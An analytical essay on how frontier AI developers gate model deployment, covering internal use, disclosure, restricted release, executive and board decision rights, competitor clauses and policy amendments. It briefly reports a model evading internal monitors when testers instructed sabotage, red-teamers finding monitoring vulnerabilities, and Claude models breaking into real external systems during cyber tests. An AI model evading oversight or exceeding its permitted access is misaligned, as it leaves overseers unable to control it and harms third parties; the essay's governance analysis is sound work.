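The overview reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. This makes the evaluation before internal use more important, because the company can rely less on catching problems afterwards.

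In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). So a company will sometimes accept the drawbacks of holding a model back from its own staff. Amodei did not name the model or give a condition for lifting the limit in that statement.

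Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI. Amodei said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A fixed wait isn't a no-deploy gate, because it can end before the company has learned anything. It does give testers 14 times as long as they had with Mythos Preview, and a drafter could turn it into a gate by requiring the model to pass a review before the wait ends. The wait also applies to only one use, so by itself it wouldn't stop staff from using the model for other work on the first day.

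### What outsiders would need to know

An internal gate is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company knows which models staff are using. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed in April that developers disclose four kinds of information:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models goes to them.
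- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what monitoring and controls are in place, and whether the company has tried to defeat them.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it will do if a model behaves worryingly.

Stix and colleagues defined internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Under that definition, a model stops being internally deployed once the company sells it, even if staff still use it to train the next model. Charnock and colleagues instead counted any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Their definition is better for a gate because these tasks remain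 dangerous after customers get access to the model.

Companies have reason to resist such disclosure, since it could show competitors how they divide their computing power. News that one company was shifting towards internal use might also push others to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality. They admit this can't fully protect a company whose practices look bad, but argue that the company benefits from finding such problems early.

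The question about trying to defeat the controls is especially useful because a company could truthfully report that it monitors internal use without telling outsiders how easily a model could get past the monitors. Anthropic's researchers manually review about 50 suspicious sequences of actions a week after automated systems have filtered the rest, thezvi reports. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues.

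Disclosure makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach, though it doesn't by itself prevent a company from using a model. Some laws now require companies to report on internal use.

### Restricted release and partner access

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview from the public and from ordinary paying customers. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, a skill attackers could also have used. Anthropic instead gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help them secure that software.

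Anthropic's safety framework required none of this. The company wrote in the system card that its decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and it rated the catastrophic risks it assessed under that policy as low. The best-known case of a company withholding a model was therefore a matter of judgement, and Anthropic could have decided otherwise without breaking its own rules. A gate will cover the next such model only if its condition includes cyberattack ability.

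In June, Anthropic (2026) described two configurations of a new model: Claude Fable 5, for general use with safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, for trusted partners. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Amodei later said the company had held Mythos back for four months. Those four months seem to start with the first internal use in February, so the partners had access for about half of that time.

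Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are two configurations of the same model, but the risk depends on which safeguards are on and who is using it. A gate's approval therefore needs to specify the safeguards and the users as well as the model.

Restricted release reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, but a partner may still misuse it, someone may steal a partner's login, or the model may do damage on its own. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where reckless actions could cause hard-to-reverse harm. A company can also come close to general release without ever deciding on it, for example by starting with 50 partners and later admitting another 5,000.

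Some outsiders get access to a model before it is released. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapons classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The figure measures how much access went unprotected and doesn't show that any contractor attempted misuse. A gate that applied only to customers would not have covered those exchanges.

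Testing can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner built the tests. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard for such tests.

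One of these incidents happened in January 2026, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed a set of test records, and the company found the incident only after identifying those records in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. The gate depends on such tests, so the company can't skip them, but it can require someone to confirm that the test environment is closed before a dangerous model runs in it.

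### Updates and published weights

A company can make a released model more dangerous without launching a new one, by training it further, connecting it to new tools, letting it work longer without supervision, or loosening a filter. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. This requirement covers a large increase in capability if the company agrees that the increase is significant.

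Small updates are harder to catch, and whether a gate catches them depends on which earlier version they are compared with. Suppose a company repeats its full review whenever a model becomes twice as capable on some scale, and each update makes it 10% more capable. If the company compares each version with the one before, it will never repeat the review. If it compares each version with the last one it fully reviewed, the eighth update triggers a new review, because 1.1^8 is about 2.14. Anthropic's comparison with its last Risk Report is closer to this second, safer method.

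Publishing the weights changes the risk much more, because the company can't recall them and anyone who downloads them can run the model without its classifiers or monitoring. Nearly all the safeguards that justified selling access would then be ineffective, so a review that approved those sales can't also justify publication. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* partly accounts for this by treating publication of an existing frontier model's weights as a change that may require a new assessment.

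The wording below would extend a gate to each of these uses.

| Use | Wording that would cover it |
|---|---|
| Internal deployment | "Outside a named test group, no employee or automated system may use the model until it passes the internal review. This applies even if customers already have access." |
| Contractors and testers | "Contractors and outside testers receive the model only with the safeguards set for their work. Before each dangerous test, a named person confirms that the test environment is closed." |
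| Restricted release | "Each approval lists the recipients, the permitted uses and the safeguards. Any addition to the recipients or uses, or removal of a safeguard, needs a new approval." |
| Updates | "The company repeats the review if it adds tools, weakens a safeguard or raises capability by a stated amount above the last fully reviewed version." |
| Published weights | "The company publishes weights only if the model meets the condition with all safeguards removed and after further training for misuse." |

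The wording for internal deployment will cause the most trouble, because the company's own researchers will want exceptions. The named test group gives them a legitimate way to study the model early. It should be small enough that somebody can review what its members do.

### How a model can miss the process altogether

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. OpenAI considered a card unnecessary because it did not class GPT-4.1 as a frontier model. It made that classification itself, and at launch outsiders had no safety report to check it against. OpenAI may well have been right that the model posed little new danger, and the missing card doesn't prove that it skipped any tests.

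Companies have similar freedom with internal models. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic includes an internal model in a Risk Report if it determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave staff access to Mythos Preview and published a Risk Report in which the most capable model discussed was Opus 4.6. It may have had a sound reason for leaving Mythos Preview out, but the public had to wait until April for an assessment of that model.

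A drafter can narrow this gap by requiring a short initial check of every new model, whatever the company calls it. The framework should state which measurements trigger the full review. If the company exempts a model, it should publish its reasons when it releases the model or gives it to staff, so that outsiders can dispute a doubtful exemption. These steps take little work for a weak model.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

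Some models may never reach customers. In 2025, Stix and colleagues expected companies to use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly for their whole time in service. Anthropic intends Model 2 for internal use only, according to thezvi, who thinks the model might be too specialised for customers or too dangerous to release.

Internal-only use prevents misuse by customers, and the company can watch a few thousand employees more closely than millions of users. But it puts the most capable model next to the company's weights, code and training systems, where a mistake or sabotage could affect every later model. The company may also never publish a system card for a model it never releases.

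A gate on general release is also much easier to obey if the company can keep using the model internally. The company loses sales, but it can still use the model to speed up its research and build the next one. If it held back Model 2 because the model was dangerous, the gate would count as a success even though the company still used the model every day.

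## Who makes the decision and who can reverse it

Senior executives decide whether to release a model at OpenAI and Anthropic, while an internal body decides at Google DeepMind. The three companies also differ in whose agreement is needed and in what happens when someone objects.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found it generally unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Governance also had the largest gap between the typical company and the best of its peers. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best provisions from the other frameworks would have scored 75%. One explanation they offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

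### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's procedure comes from the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which the company was still using on 1 September 2026. The decision passes through six steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for more evidence first, such as a laboratory study or a test by outside experts.
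3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could come about, the safeguards against each, how well they work, and the residual risk.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes other conditions for release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
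6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

As in 2023, the advisory group can't stop a release, and the chief executive may decide without it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and its chair, who settles any disagreement within the group. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI says this is meant to combine continuity with fresh thinking, but the leadership could also remove a member who kept advising against releases by not reappointing them, without having to dismiss them.

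OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. That is sensible for a company that releases models often, but it also encourages the group to look for a way to release the model when the right advice may be to wait.

The group does have the final say on one matter, whether the framework covers a model in unclear cases. This could be a significant power, because a model outside the framework never reaches the later steps. But the leadership's right to act without the group may extend to this question too.

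No director has to approve a release beforehand, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the board learns of it and acts.

The advisory group also depends on the preparedness staff who write its reports, and the leadership that makes the release decision controls their resources. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintained that the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Even if OpenAI is right, the framework sets no minimum number of staff for this work.

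### How Anthropic decides

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which was still current on 2 December 2026, the company's subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for gaps and weak methods, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy or develop as a result.

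Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is meant to hold the company to its public mission, and Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. The trust appoints its own new members, and in July 2026 it appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

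The policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the officer together, which suggests that either can refuse. But Anthropic does not say what happens if they disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the officer at will, doing so may be enough to overturn the officer's refusal.

The officer also interprets the policy, proposes changes to it, reviews major contracts for consistency with it and receives reports of possible breaches. Someone with all these duties will know the policy very well and be hard to bypass. But if the officer defers too much to the chief executive, all these checks weaken at once. Stelling and colleagues still gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated risk officer, a criterion on which the median company scored zero.

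Anthropic's board and trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. OpenAI states that its board may reverse a release, but Anthropic's policy has no equivalent statement. A board can ordinarily overrule or replace a chief executive anyway, and *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the trust controls Anthropic's board. But changing the directors or dismissing the chief executive is a drastic way to stop one model. Kahn also expects Anthropic's planned stock market listing to put increasing pressure on this structure.

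Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. This is a smaller power that it might use more readily. The review gives the trustees a second opinion, but the company doesn't have to hold the model back while they wait for it.

The timing of Risk Reports further weakens the board's role. The reports are not tied to individual releases, and they cover models that customers may already be using. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant decisions. The directors could therefore receive the full report on a model months after its launch.

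### When Anthropic's board and trust must approve

Anthropic requires both bodies' approval in one case, when marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed. The company would then argue that its models add relatively little to the danger other developers' models already pose.

If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk, it must use the Risk Report to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected the assessment, set out the benefits of proceeding, and describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk is a major part of the justification, the chief executive and the officer cannot approve the report by themselves.

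Involving the board makes sense here because the executives would be admitting that the overall danger is high and proposing to continue anyway, for a reason that also serves the company's commercial interests. The trustees, who own no shares, are better placed to judge that reason.

But whether the rule applies depends on which argument the executives use, not on the size of the risk. Two equally dangerous models could therefore be treated differently. If the executives concede that the first model's safeguards are inadequate and point out that two rivals already sell something similar, they have to go to the board and the trust. If they take a more hopeful view of the same safeguards on the second model and conclude that the risk is acceptable, they need nobody else's approval, even if their evidence is weak. This gives an executive who wants to avoid the board a reason to be optimistic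 about safeguards.

The executives also appear to judge whether marginal risk played a major role or only a partial one. The board and the trust approve the Risk Report, but there is no stated requirement that they do so before the release. Anyone copying this rule should require advance approval of the release itself.

### What is public about Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, as ConductAtlas summarises it, requires an internal body to approve a safety case before broad deployment. The February 2025 version gave three councils as examples: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so outsiders couldn't tell which of them would review a particular model.

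A body that must approve a release has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. How much more it has in practice depends on whether the chief executive of Google DeepMind or of Google can overrule it, and on who chooses its members. All these bodies are internal, so the reviewers presumably work for the company whose product they review. Google DeepMind was not among the four companies that Stelling and colleagues named as having a risk officer or a close equivalent.

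### What happens to an objection

The rules on records and appointments show how visible a disagreement would be at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can refuse a release | The chief executive or a designee; the board can reverse the decision afterwards | The chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, on the natural reading; the board and the trust in the marginal-risk case |
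| Who can go ahead despite reviewers' objections | The chief executive or a designee | The chief executive and the officer together |
| What the company must record | The advisory group's decision and reasoning | The Risk Report and internal comments, which go to the board and the trust |
| What the company must publish | Its reasoning for major deployments | The Risk Report, with redactions |
| Who appoints the reviewers | The company's leadership | Not stated for the experts or the officer; the trust appoints its own members |
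| Who pays them | OpenAI, since they are its own leaders | Anthropic, since the experts and the officer are its staff |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a written justification for accepting the residual risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. OpenAI draws on the advisory group's recommendations when writing it. If something goes wrong later, the document is useful evidence of what the company believed at the time.

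Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose that it released a model against its reviewers' advice. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the reviewers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and could compare it with what the company did. The public gets OpenAI's reasons for the deployment and any other context that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". OpenAI could leave out an objection that the chief executive rejected, because it was not decisive in that sense.

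Anthropic's practice of sending the internal comments to its board is worth copying because it prevents executives from presenting a false consensus. But the executives don't have to answer the comments. Under a stronger rule, whoever overrides an objection would have to send the board a signed written explanation before the release, and the company would later publish at least that an override took place.

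But if publishing an override would be embarrassing, executives have a reason to press the reviewers to withdraw their objection, which would leave no override to publish. The rule should therefore preserve the reviewers' first written recommendation even if they change their minds.

### Challenger and the reversed burden of proof

A reversal of this kind came before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, described the decision in its 1986 report.

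On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature in their flight experience. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would not work properly in the cold. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break in the call, overruled their engineers and sent a signed recommendation to launch.

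Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that a launch was unsafe. He called this the complete reverse of a normal flight review, where the people who want to launch must show that launching is safe. The engineers had too little data on cold launches to prove their case, but under the normal burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait.

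The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at Marshall's urging, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who gave the final approval did not know that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. Earlier, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, had placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then regularly waived it himself.

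The accident shows that people can reverse the burden of proof in a single evening without changing a written rule, though one case can't show how often schedule pressure leads to a bad decision. A company can make such a reversal harder by deciding in advance what happens when the reviewers are unsure.

For some of its internal work, OpenAI puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. When its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Its advisory group has no similar power to pause a release, although the stakes there may be higher.

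### Four ways to arrange the decision

**An adviser** reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, as OpenAI's group does. This arrangement requires little more than time for the review and leaves one person clearly accountable. It fails when the decision-maker ignores the advice or the adviser starts recommending whatever the decision-maker is likely to accept. The second failure is harder to detect because the record then contains no disagreements. An adviser is most useful when the board learns of overrides quickly and the executive who wants the release can't choose the adviser's successor.

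**A joint signature** means two people must both approve, as Anthropic's policy seems to require. If each of them, judging alone, would wrongly approve 20% of dangerous models and wrongly refuse 10% of safe ones, and they judge independently, requiring both signatures would cut wrong approvals to 4% of dangerous models but raise wrong refusals to 19% of safe ones.

Much of that benefit disappears if the second person defers to the first. If the officer simply follows the chief executive half the time, the share of dangerous models that both approve triples:

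0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12%

The officer should therefore record a judgement before learning the chief executive's. The rule also needs to state that the model stays on hold if the two disagree, because otherwise the more senior person is likely to decide. Even a clear requirement for a second approval can fail if somebody goes ahead without it, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had reviewed the test.

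**An independent veto** belongs to someone the chief executive can't appoint, pay or dismiss. This deals best with the conflict of interest, but an outsider needs time and access to understand the model, and may still rely on the company's staff for evidence. The company also has to accept that someone with no responsibility for its finances can cost it a lot of money.

The most likely failure is that the holder never uses the veto. The downside of a refusal is immediate and visible, and everyone will know who caused it. The harm from an approval may never happen, and if it did, many people would share the blame. Each approval also makes the first refusal seem more dramatic. Outsiders would struggle to spot the problem from a run of approvals. If one model in ten deserved refusal, a competent and willing veto-holder would still approve 20 in a row about 12% of the time (0.9^20).

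A person with veto power can also be too cautious. If they expect blame for a disaster but not for a delay, they may refuse nearly everything, and staff will then look for ways to keep models out of the process.

Giving reviewers smaller powers helps with both problems. A reviewer who can order another test, limit the number of users or approve a release for 30 days doesn't have to choose between full approval and a public confrontation. The rule should also require the reviewer's consent before release. If the reviewer can only object, the release goes ahead when they are too busy, absent or afraid to do so.

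Requiring **board approval only above a set capability level** reserves directors' time for the most dangerous models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, suggest it as a relatively undemanding commitment that would make Anthropic meaningfully more accountable. It would also close the gap in the marginal-risk rule, since executives could not avoid board review by choosing a different argument.

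The delay depends on how often the directors meet. If they approve models only at quarterly meetings, a model that becomes ready at a random time will wait six and a half weeks on average. A special meeting could cut that to days, but directors who have only days to read the evidence are more likely to accept management's summary of it. Directors may also be reluctant to hold back an important product because they oversee the company's finances.

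Requiring a board vote would also add to the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw that incentive in its own old policy. The trigger should therefore be a fixed test result or a finding by the reviewers, and the chief executive should not be able to change the trigger.

Most companies would probably do best to require a joint signature for ordinary releases, which is quick enough, and the consent of a board or trust for models above a high threshold, where it is worth the delay. Advisers would still prepare the evidence for both. A veto-holder outside the company offers the most protection, but only if that person has enough access to disagree with the company's experts on the substance.

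### The Qualified Person for medicines

Under European medicines law, an internal reviewer can have real power while working for the manufacturer. Directive 2001/83/EC, the European Union's code for human medicines, requires every authorised manufacturer to have at least one "Qualified Person" permanently at its disposal. This person must meet minimum education and experience requirements, and must make sure that each batch of a medicine complies with the law and with the medicine's marketing authorisation.

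The Qualified Person certifies each batch in a register as it is released, and the manufacturer must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. National authorities must have ways to enforce this personal duty, and they may suspend a Qualified Person who faces proceedings for failing to fulfil it. A manager who wants to ship a doubtful batch is therefore asking a colleague to risk their career, which gives the colleague a strong reason to refuse and a respectable explanation for refusing.

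An AI company could adopt much of this without a law. It could require a named person to sign for every release, specify the qualifications for the role, and keep a register that directors can inspect. However, it could not give that person a legal duty to the public or let a regulator suspend them. Without these, the person signing would be much less able to resist a determined chief executive.

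The Qualified Person also has an easier task, which is to check whether a batch of medicine matches a detailed specification. A public regulator has already approved that specification and decided that the medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. An AI reviewer has to judge a new model against words like "sufficiently" and "acceptable", so even a reviewer with a personal legal duty could defend signing off on almost any model.

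## Exceptions, competitor clauses and changes to the framework

A company can release a dangerous model without breaching its own gate. The framework may contain an exception that fits the case, or the company may argue that its model adds little to the danger from other developers' models. If neither applies, it can amend the framework and release the model under the new wording. A reviewer with a veto couldn't call any of these a breach, so anyone judging a gate has to read the exceptions and the amendment procedure as carefully as the gate's condition.

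Some exceptions do little to weaken a gate. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. If Anthropic couldn't put those safeguards in place immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that were quicker to build but gave the same assurance as the ASL-3 safeguards, such as blocking some answers or passing questions in a risky field to a weaker model. If no interim measure was good enough, the company had to withdraw the model until it met the ASL-3 standard.

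An exception like this changes the method but keeps the level of protection, provided the two executives judge "the same assurance" honestly. A competitor clause, by contrast, can lower the level of protection.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI put such a clause into its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with a High or Critical capability and doesn't protect it with comparable safeguards. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability, but only if it:

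- assesses that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- publicly acknowledges that it is making the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer may be easy to meet. If that developer has no safeguards, almost any would be enough. Two careful companies with the same clause could both lower their safeguards to just above the level of a careless third. The requirement not to "meaningfully" raise the overall risk should prevent that, but OpenAI makes the assessment itself, and the word leaves it a lot of discretion.

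The duty to acknowledge the change is the most useful to outsiders, because they can check it. If OpenAI quietly weakened its safeguards and later cited a competitor as the reason, it would have broken its own rule. But the clause has no end date and doesn't oblige OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor improves its own.

### When a marginal-risk argument is sound

The reasoning behind the clause works well for some dangers, such as misuse, and badly for others. An attacker needs only one model, so the misuse risk from OpenAI's model can largely overlap with the risk from a rival's. Suppose a rival's unprotected model would help 60 out of every 100 would-be attackers, and OpenAI's model without safeguards would help the same 60 and 5 more. OpenAI's model looks very dangerous by itself, but releasing it after the rival's would help only 5 more attackers.

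Loss of control is different. Suppose that each developer's most advanced model has a 1% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. With five such developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

The fifth developer to go ahead adds almost as much risk as the first. But each of the five could truthfully say that the other four account for most of the risk, and if they all go ahead for that reason, the total risk is nearly five times what one of them alone would have posed.

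A drafter who wants a competitor clause should therefore limit it to misuse and require evidence that attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. That evidence is strongest when a rival has published a model's weights, since nobody can recall them, and weak when the rival could soon fix its safeguards. OpenAI's clause sensibly covers one type of capability at a time, but one of those types is AI self-improvement, where the risks from the rival's model and OpenAI's own probably overlap much less.

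In its current policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the combined risk from everyone's models. Keeping this promise prevents one abuse of the marginal-risk argument, in which a company cites its small marginal risk to make the total risk look small.

### From an emergency exception to Appendix A

Anthropic's competitor clause began as a footnote in its 2023 policy. The company said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. AI would also have to be helpful for the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

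The second version of the policy made the exception much broader. By May 2025, the footnote applied if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and its actions posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

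Anthropic had first illustrated the exception with a rogue state, but an ordinary competitor could now trigger it. The company still had to lobby a government, but no longer had to consult one before acting. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor. However, the footnote was part of the rule on policy changes, so lowering the safeguards would presumably have needed the board's approval.

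Version 3.0 reversed the clause. Earlier versions started from a strict rule and let Anthropic relax it if competitors were careless. The current text starts without a general duty to delay and adds one if competitors are careful or far behind. Appendix A of version 3.4 describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
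- **Competitors have strong safety measures.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can tell, and delay as needed until it does.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt the safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the standard, but won't necessarily delay anything.

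The duty to delay therefore disappears in the situation that worries most people, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. It can also disappear because Anthropic lacks evidence about its competitors. Suppose four competitors are near the threshold, and for each there is an independent 80% chance that it is careful and that Anthropic can get strong evidence of this. Anthropic will then have the evidence it needs about all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). The company says that "in many cases" it won't have enough information to tell whether a situation applies.

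### Eight amendments in under three years

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy. The table shows the changes that matter most for a no-deploy gate, as Anthropic describes them in its changelog and on its policy page.

| Version | Effective | Change | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy | |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | The ability to replicate autonomously leads to more testing and preparation, where it used to require stricter safeguards automatically; the longest interval between full tests doubles to six months | Looser |
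| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states | Tighter, though the safeguards were still undefined |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes more insiders from the security standard | Looser |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces the general duty to have safeguards first with public goals, Risk Reports and Appendix A | Much looser on release, stricter on disclosure |
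| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold by the pace of AI progress; states that Anthropic may still pause voluntarily | Harder to trigger than one reading of 3.0 |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel weapons and the rules for updates between Risk Reports | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrows the AI research threshold; requires Anthropic to disclose redactions; lets it limit fully unredacted reports to 200 employees | Mixed |

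Some of these changes gave outsiders more power or information, and frequent amendment doesn't prove bad faith. But in some cases, a company relaxed a rule soon after breaking it or shortly before the rule would have become burdensome.

Before the 2024 revision, Anthropic reviewed its compliance with its first policy and found that it had fallen short in several small ways. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one area weren't designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. The new version extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic disclosed the lapses itself and had decent reasons for the changes, including that the short interval led teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing, but the revision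 still shows that the company can extend a deadline after missing it.

The May 2025 change is more troubling because of its timing. On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 standard for protecting model weights from theft. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, the employees best placed to steal a model. It defined them as people who have standing access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

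Anthropic called this a minor revision. It argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. It also argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. The comparison with jailbreaks is plausible, but the point about numbers is weaker, because one thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded copy. Outsiders can't tell whether Opus 4 would have failed the old standard, and the change meant Anthropic didn't have to show that the model would have passed.

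Anthropic also now promises less notice of amendments. In 2025, it promised to publish each new version before it took effect. It now promises to do so "prior to or on" the effective date, so outsiders may learn of a change only once it applies. A mandatory waiting period would prevent this and stop a company from amending a rule during the week of a launch.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

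The largest change came in February 2026. Before that, version 2.2 required Anthropic to describe the safeguards for each capability threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached it. If the company couldn't show that the safeguards met the standard, it would "restrict model deployment and further scaling". Anthropic hadn't yet written the safeguards for the higher thresholds, but the policy implied that it would have to stop if it couldn't build them.

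Anthropic's main reason for dropping this was a collective-action problem, in which each company acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe.

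In a hypothetical example, two firms each have a risky new model that they can hold or release. If both hold, each earns 3 from its older models. If both release, each earns 5. A firm that releases alone earns 8, while the other earns nothing. Each risky release also lowers each firm's result by 3 in expected harm, since a catastrophe would hurt everyone. Each cell in the table lists Firm A's result first and Firm B's second.

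| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 3, 3 | −3, 5 |
| **A releases** | 5, −3 | −1, −1 |

A gains 2 by releasing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get −1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

A conditional promise can solve the problem. If A does whatever B does, and B believes this, then B gets 3 by holding and −1 by releasing, so it will hold. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors follows this logic. Such a promise works only if the firms can check each other's safeguards, and agreements between companies also raise legal and practical difficulties.

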